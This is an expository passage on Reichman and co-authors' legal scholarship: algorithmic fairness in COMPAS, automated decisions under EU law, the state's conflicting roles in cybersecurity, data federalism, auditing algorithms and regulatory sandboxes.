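The fairness dispute began with a 2016 analysis by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica. They compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether those defendants reoffended over the next two years. COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a rating meant much the same whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's data support this, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white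 defendants rated higher risk did reoffend.

Both sides had calculated correctly. Suppose 50 people in one group of 100 will reoffend, and 30 in another group of the same size. A program flags 75 people in the first group and 25 in the second. In both groups, 60% of those flagged reoffend and 20% of the others do, so a flag means the same thing for everyone. Yet the program has flagged 30 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend, and only 10 of the 70 in the second. When reoffending rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no program can equalise all these figures at once. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and courts and legislatures normally make such value judgements. The data can also mislead, because a group that the police watch more closely will have more recorded offences.

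Secrecy was only part of the problem with COMPAS, as many learning systems are opaque even to their developers. Reichman and Sartor discuss research on making such systems explainable, but note that a technically complete explanation may still not give grounds the law accepts, as a legal explanation must. Defenders of algorithms point out that judges' thinking is hidden too. Reichman and Sartor report the reply that a duty to give reasons still helps, because an official who knows she must explain a decision has to consider whether she can defend it. Language models complicate this because they can generate fluent reasons on request. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner doubts that those reasons actually produced the model's decision.

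### Scores and frozen practice

Reichman and Sartor object to scores even when they are accurate. In a liberal democracy people are supposed to write their own life stories, and offices that pass along a person's score treat part of that story as already written. An unfavourable prediction can also help bring about the outcome it predicts, for example when a low score keeps a student out of a course. But they accept that a state without any scores might serve people worse. They want people to be able to understand and contest their scores, and attention to be paid to where officials may use them.

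In one of their examples, Britain cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic and used an algorithm that drew on past results to help set grades. Students objected, partly because an exam is supposed to measure what the individual does on the day. Their most extreme example, China's social credit system, is less accurate. The system has consisted largely of blacklists and official records, with numerical scores for individuals mostly in local trials, whereas they describe a score for every citizen's trustworthiness.

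Predictions can also make an agency less likely to change how it decides cases. Reichman and Sartor describe software that shows officials how similar cases were decided, for example that 97% went one way. An official remains free to disagree, but agreeing is quicker and easier to defend, and her decision then becomes part of the data used for the next prediction. Past practice gains authority even though no one has decided that it was right. The American jurist Roscoe Pound warned in 1908 that mechanical judging would petrify the law, and such software could have the same effect.

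In a note, Reichman and Sartor mention the reply that writing an interpretation into software gives critics something specific to challenge, and that one correction then reaches every case. This reply works for rules that people have written out by hand, but much less well for a neural network, where there may be no written interpretation to challenge.

### Three decisions

Reichman and Sartor would robustly delegate authority to algorithms only for technical applications of clearly defined norms. The matter must also be fairly minor, the data must be simple and verifiable, and there must be a right of appeal. The appeal may go to another machine first but must ultimately reach a human.

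Issuing a speeding fine from a traffic camera can be left to an algorithm because the limit is a number, the fine is small, and the driver can check the photograph and the camera's calibration record. Machine learning might help to read the number plate, but it has no part in deciding what counts as speeding. A driver who was rushing a badly injured child to hospital may deserve an exception, and can appeal to a human for one. If the driver would also lose their licence, the penalty is no longer so minor.

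A benefit claim is harder to automate when it fits the purpose of a rule but not its wording. Suppose a carer's allowance goes to people who live "at the same address" as the person they look after, and a woman who cares for her father all day lives in the flat across the landing. A program will refuse her even if its data are correct, and she may live on that money. Software could approve the standard claims and send any it would refuse to an official. Relying on appeals alone would be risky, because the people who most need the money may be the least able to appeal.

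Bail fails nearly every condition for leaving a decision to an algorithm. The defendant's liberty is at stake, and the judge has to weigh it against public safety and the risk of flight. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody can find out whether that person would have fled. An appeal may succeed only after the defendant has spent weeks in jail. A risk estimate could still inform the judge, though it would have all the problems of COMPAS, and the judge would have to make the decision herself.

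Reichman and Sartor also write that humans must be in or at least over the loop in every public use of AI. Automatic speeding fines meet this requirement only if the right to appeal to a human, or general supervision of the system, counts as being over the loop.

### The position in EU law

European Union law takes a similar approach. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that need such decisions and for laws that authorise them with suitable safeguards. The word "solely" seems to let authorities avoid the rule by adding a human who approves everything. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed that gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding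 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it.

The AI Act of 2024 classes systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts. Their providers must design them so that a human overseer can understand their limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much, and override their results. The Act's preamble adds that a human must make the final decision in court. The Act set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for such systems.

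## The state as user and regulator of technology

Besides applying software to people, the state buys it like any other customer, breaks into other people's systems and regulates the companies that build software. Reichman and Eldar Haber, a colleague in the Haifa law faculty, examine how these activities conflict in *The User, the Superuser, and the Regulator* (2020), an article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*.

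Reichman had worked on the regulation of technology for some years. According to the University of Haifa, his science ministry grant was for a study of the legal regulation of cyber. The programme for *Cyber Regulation, Policy and Theory* (2016), a summer workshop of the Minerva Center for the Rule of Law under Extreme Conditions, lists him as opening the first session with an introduction to the centre's research on cyber regulation.

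"Cyber" is a vague word. Reichman and Haber's working definition covers "digital-to-digital" defence, offence and surveillance, in which one digital system protects, attacks or watches another. It would include malware that shuts down a power station's computers, but not the bombing of the station.

### Three roles in one state

The state is a user when its ministries, hospitals and courts depend on products that others develop and maintain. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. Several US federal departments trusted the company and installed the update, just as thousands of other customers did, including private businesses.

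A superuser is one of a few entities that can attack, defend or watch on a scale that affects many or all others. A large signals intelligence agency is the obvious example, but Reichman and Haber do not limit the category to states, and a company that runs a worldwide platform might also qualify.

As a regulator, the state faces demands that it cannot fully reconcile. Users, including public bodies, want protection and a stable environment for innovation. Superusers want exemptions, and in return offer to cooperate with the rest of the regulator's agenda and to maintain an advantage over the country's adversaries. The regulator also has a weak bargaining position, because its authority is divided among many agencies and much of the industry operates across borders.

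The conflict arose, for example, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. The flaw was valuable to the NSA as a superuser only while it stayed unfixed, but every public body that ran Windows needed it fixed, as did any agency responsible for the security of the country's networks. The NSA reportedly used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft.

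In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to leak NSA tools. Microsoft issued a patch against one of them, EternalBlue, in March 2017, a month before the group released it. In May the WannaCry malware used EternalBlue to spread among unpatched computers, and it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. An earlier warning would have given the hospitals more time to install the patch, though some might still not have installed it.

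### Functional separation of powers

Reichman and Haber map which state organs do what in cyberspace, and they treat the state as several actors with different interests. Their subtitle refers to a "functional" separation of powers and to the "plurality of the state". The usual division into legislature, executive and judiciary does not help much with EternalBlue, because the agencies that wanted the flaw open and those that needed it closed all belonged to the executive. The article ends with preliminary recommendations for easing the tensions between the state's different actors.

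For public law, the obvious worry is that an agency will decide its own case. If the agency that wants to exploit a flaw also decides whether to report it, nobody with the opposite interest has a say. The United States tries to prevent this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which representatives of several agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw. But the NSA provides the secretariat, and users outside government are not represented. Agreements with outside suppliers can also keep a flaw out of the process. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

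A government could go further and put attack and defence in separate organisations. A review group appointed by President Obama recommended in 2013 that the NSA give up most of its defensive work. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its directorates for spying and for protecting information. A serious argument for merging them is that people who break into systems learn which defences fail. Separation protects defence, the weaker interest, but loses some of that knowledge. The size of the loss is hard to judge from outside because most of the relevant facts are secret.

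### Sharing data between agencies

In *Algorithms and Regulation*, Reichman and Sartor apply similar reasoning to the data the state holds. They ask whether each agency should keep its own data or all agencies should share one database.

A single database is easier for the state to protect than many, and the state can log everyone who looks at it. Agencies are less likely to hold contradictory records about the same person. Errors should also be rarer, since a citizen or an official at any agency may notice a mistake, and algorithms make fewer errors when their data is cleaner.

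If all the data is kept in a single database, a thief who gets in gets all of it. Reichman and Sartor are also concerned about the people who are allowed in, because access to data is a form of power. A special interest or an illiberal government that took control of the database could use it to manage public opinion, favour supporters and discriminate against others.

They therefore propose "data federalism", under which an agency would have to justify a request for another agency's data and pass a check before receiving it. Its use of the data would be monitored in real time and reviewed afterward. The name comes from federal states, which divide power between levels of government so that each can check the other.

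Israel had a dispute of this kind in March 2020, when the government let the Shin Bet, its internal security service, use phone-location data to find people who had been near coronavirus patients. The Shin Bet already had the technology, and tracing contacts by interview was slow. But the government was now using a counterterrorism tool on the general population. On 26 April the Supreme Court held that the government could not continue the tracking without legislation from the Knesset. The tracking continued after the judgment, but the government had to defend it in public.

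Reichman and Sartor accept that data federalism would make access more cumbersome and cost money to monitor. A family that needs several benefits might have to wait while agencies justify each transfer. The checks could be lighter for a routine query about one person, such as confirming an address, than for a request to copy a whole database. They depend on technical protocols that make misuse detectable, and in 2021 Reichman and Sartor thought agencies had little incentive to develop them.

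### Algorithms that audit algorithms

Regulators already use software to check companies' records on health and pollution. Reichman and Sartor want them to develop tools that can also find illegal algorithms, by which they mean algorithms that use unlawful criteria or processes or pursue unlawful outcomes.

Suppose a car insurer sets prices with a learning system, and the law forbids ethnic discrimination. An auditing program could submit 10,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the surname. If one set of surnames consistently gets higher quotes, the system is using a forbidden criterion. If the quotes match, the system might still charge some ethnic groups more through their postcodes. The program can measure that difference, but whether it is illegal depends on how the law treats a factor that both predicts accidents and tracks ethnicity. A legislature or a court has to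 decide that before the program can test whether the insurer is complying.

Companies can also design software to cheat an audit. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only during the test. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Auditors of algorithms would likewise need to observe a system in ordinary use as well as during tests. Reichman and Sartor note that industry can also use algorithms to try to predict a regulator's decisions, or use automated nudges (prompts designed to steer behaviour) to get the reaction it wants from officials.

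Besides better auditing tools, an agency needs trained staff and a reason to follow up on what the tools find, and courts may need new procedures for examining an algorithm. Reichman and Sartor doubt that this calls for a wholesale revolution. They review regulators' existing instruments and suggest how each might apply.

| Instrument | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Give some information about an algorithm to the agency and some to customers |
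| Licensing | Require certain algorithms to meet standards such as privacy by design |
| Civil and criminal liability | Match responsibility to the people and firms able to prevent the harm |
| Taxes and subsidies | Tax opacity or subsidise explainability |
| Insurance | Use premiums to reward safer conduct |

The tax on opacity is the most unusual idea and probably the hardest to carry out, since a tax authority would have to measure opacity. A company could lower its bill by offering a plausible explanation that had little to do with how its system worked. Insurance has a different complication, because insurers themselves use machine learning to predict individual risks, and the more precisely they do this, the less the insured share risks with one another.

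Regulators also have to decide which problem they are trying to solve. Markets built on data tend to concentrate, which harms competition. The same concentration makes it easier to manipulate voters, but fixing one problem may not fix the other. Breaking up a dominant platform, for example, could lower prices but leave several smaller companies that all manipulate people.

### Why "deregulation" misleads

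Reichman and Sartor argue that the state cannot respond to these difficulties by leaving algorithms alone, as some people propose, because some form of regulation covers every human activity. Even if no agency has rules for a product, the law of property, contract and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) still determines who must pay when the product causes harm.

In one of their examples, the drug company Teva sued in Israel over baby formula. Teva alleged that the importer of a rival brand and a marketing firm had used fake online profiles to spread false information about its product. Even without a special rule on such campaigns, a court would have to decide whether the defendants were liable and perhaps whether they had a duty to reveal who was behind the profiles.

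Their other example is Facebook's suit against NSO, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. Facebook and its messaging service WhatsApp sued in California in October 2019, alleging that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to plant spyware on about 1,400 phones. NSO claimed immunity because its customers were foreign states, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2021. In December 2024 the trial judge held NSO liable for breaking federal and Californian hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. That October the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, and NSO appealed.

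Reichman and Sartor were right that a civil court could set limits on the spyware trade. But the court took five years to find NSO liable, and the compensation covered WhatsApp's costs, not the harm to the people whose phones NSO's customers had hacked. Neither those people nor the governments that had targeted them were parties to the case. Someone who favours deregulation could accept all of this and still prefer lawsuits to an agency. That would still be a choice between kinds of regulation, which differ in who sets the limits and whether they do so before or after the harm.

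NSO was also subject to specialised regulation, since Israel's Defence Ministry licenses its exports. In 2024, journalists reported on leaked files indicating that Israeli officials had seized documents from the company in 2020 to keep them out of the American case. If so, the state both regulated NSO and shielded it, the kind of conflict Reichman and Haber had described.

### Sandboxes and legal theory

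Reichman appears to have published little on AI since the 2021 chapter, although his profiles list it as a current interest. He has not yet publicly set out his conclusions on regulatory sandboxes in any detail.

The University of Haifa describes regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials, as one of the methods of risk assessment on which Reichman writes. Sandboxes are more commonly seen as mainly a way to help companies reach the market sooner. If the purpose is to assess risk, a trial can succeed even when the regulator ends up refusing the product.

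The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox by August 2026. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. Civil liability therefore still regulates companies in a sandbox, as Reichman and Sartor would expect. Sandboxes also raise ordinary questions of public law, such as who authorised the regulator to relax a rule and whether competitors had an equal chance to take part. Officials who have spent a year helping a company with its trial may also find it hard to judge the result impartially.

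The closing pages of *Algorithms and Regulation* give some idea of where Reichman's legal theory is heading. Law today consists mostly of messages in words. People read or hear a rule, work out what it requires and then comply, evade it or protest. Reichman and Sartor describe two ways AI could displace this. The state could control behaviour directly, for example by disabling a car instead of forbidding its owner to drive. Or an AI system could tell people what to do in each situation without giving them the underlying rules, as a satnav gives a driver the next turn but no map.

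They also discuss a proposal for "personalised law", in which a system would predict each person's abilities and set the rules accordingly. A skilled driver might get a higher speed limit than a less skilled one. This could serve the purpose of speed limits better than a single limit for everyone, but neighbours could no longer tell by comparing their limits whether the state was treating them equally.

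States have long used physical controls such as speed bumps, and most people already learn what the law requires from a form or a lawyer. But Reichman and Sartor fear that people will lose access to the rule itself, without which they can't argue that an instruction is wrong. Language models have made the satnav comparison less exact since 2021, because a person can now ask the system for the rule. The answer may be made up, as it was in the Ramat Gan case, so people still need a way to look up the law without the system.
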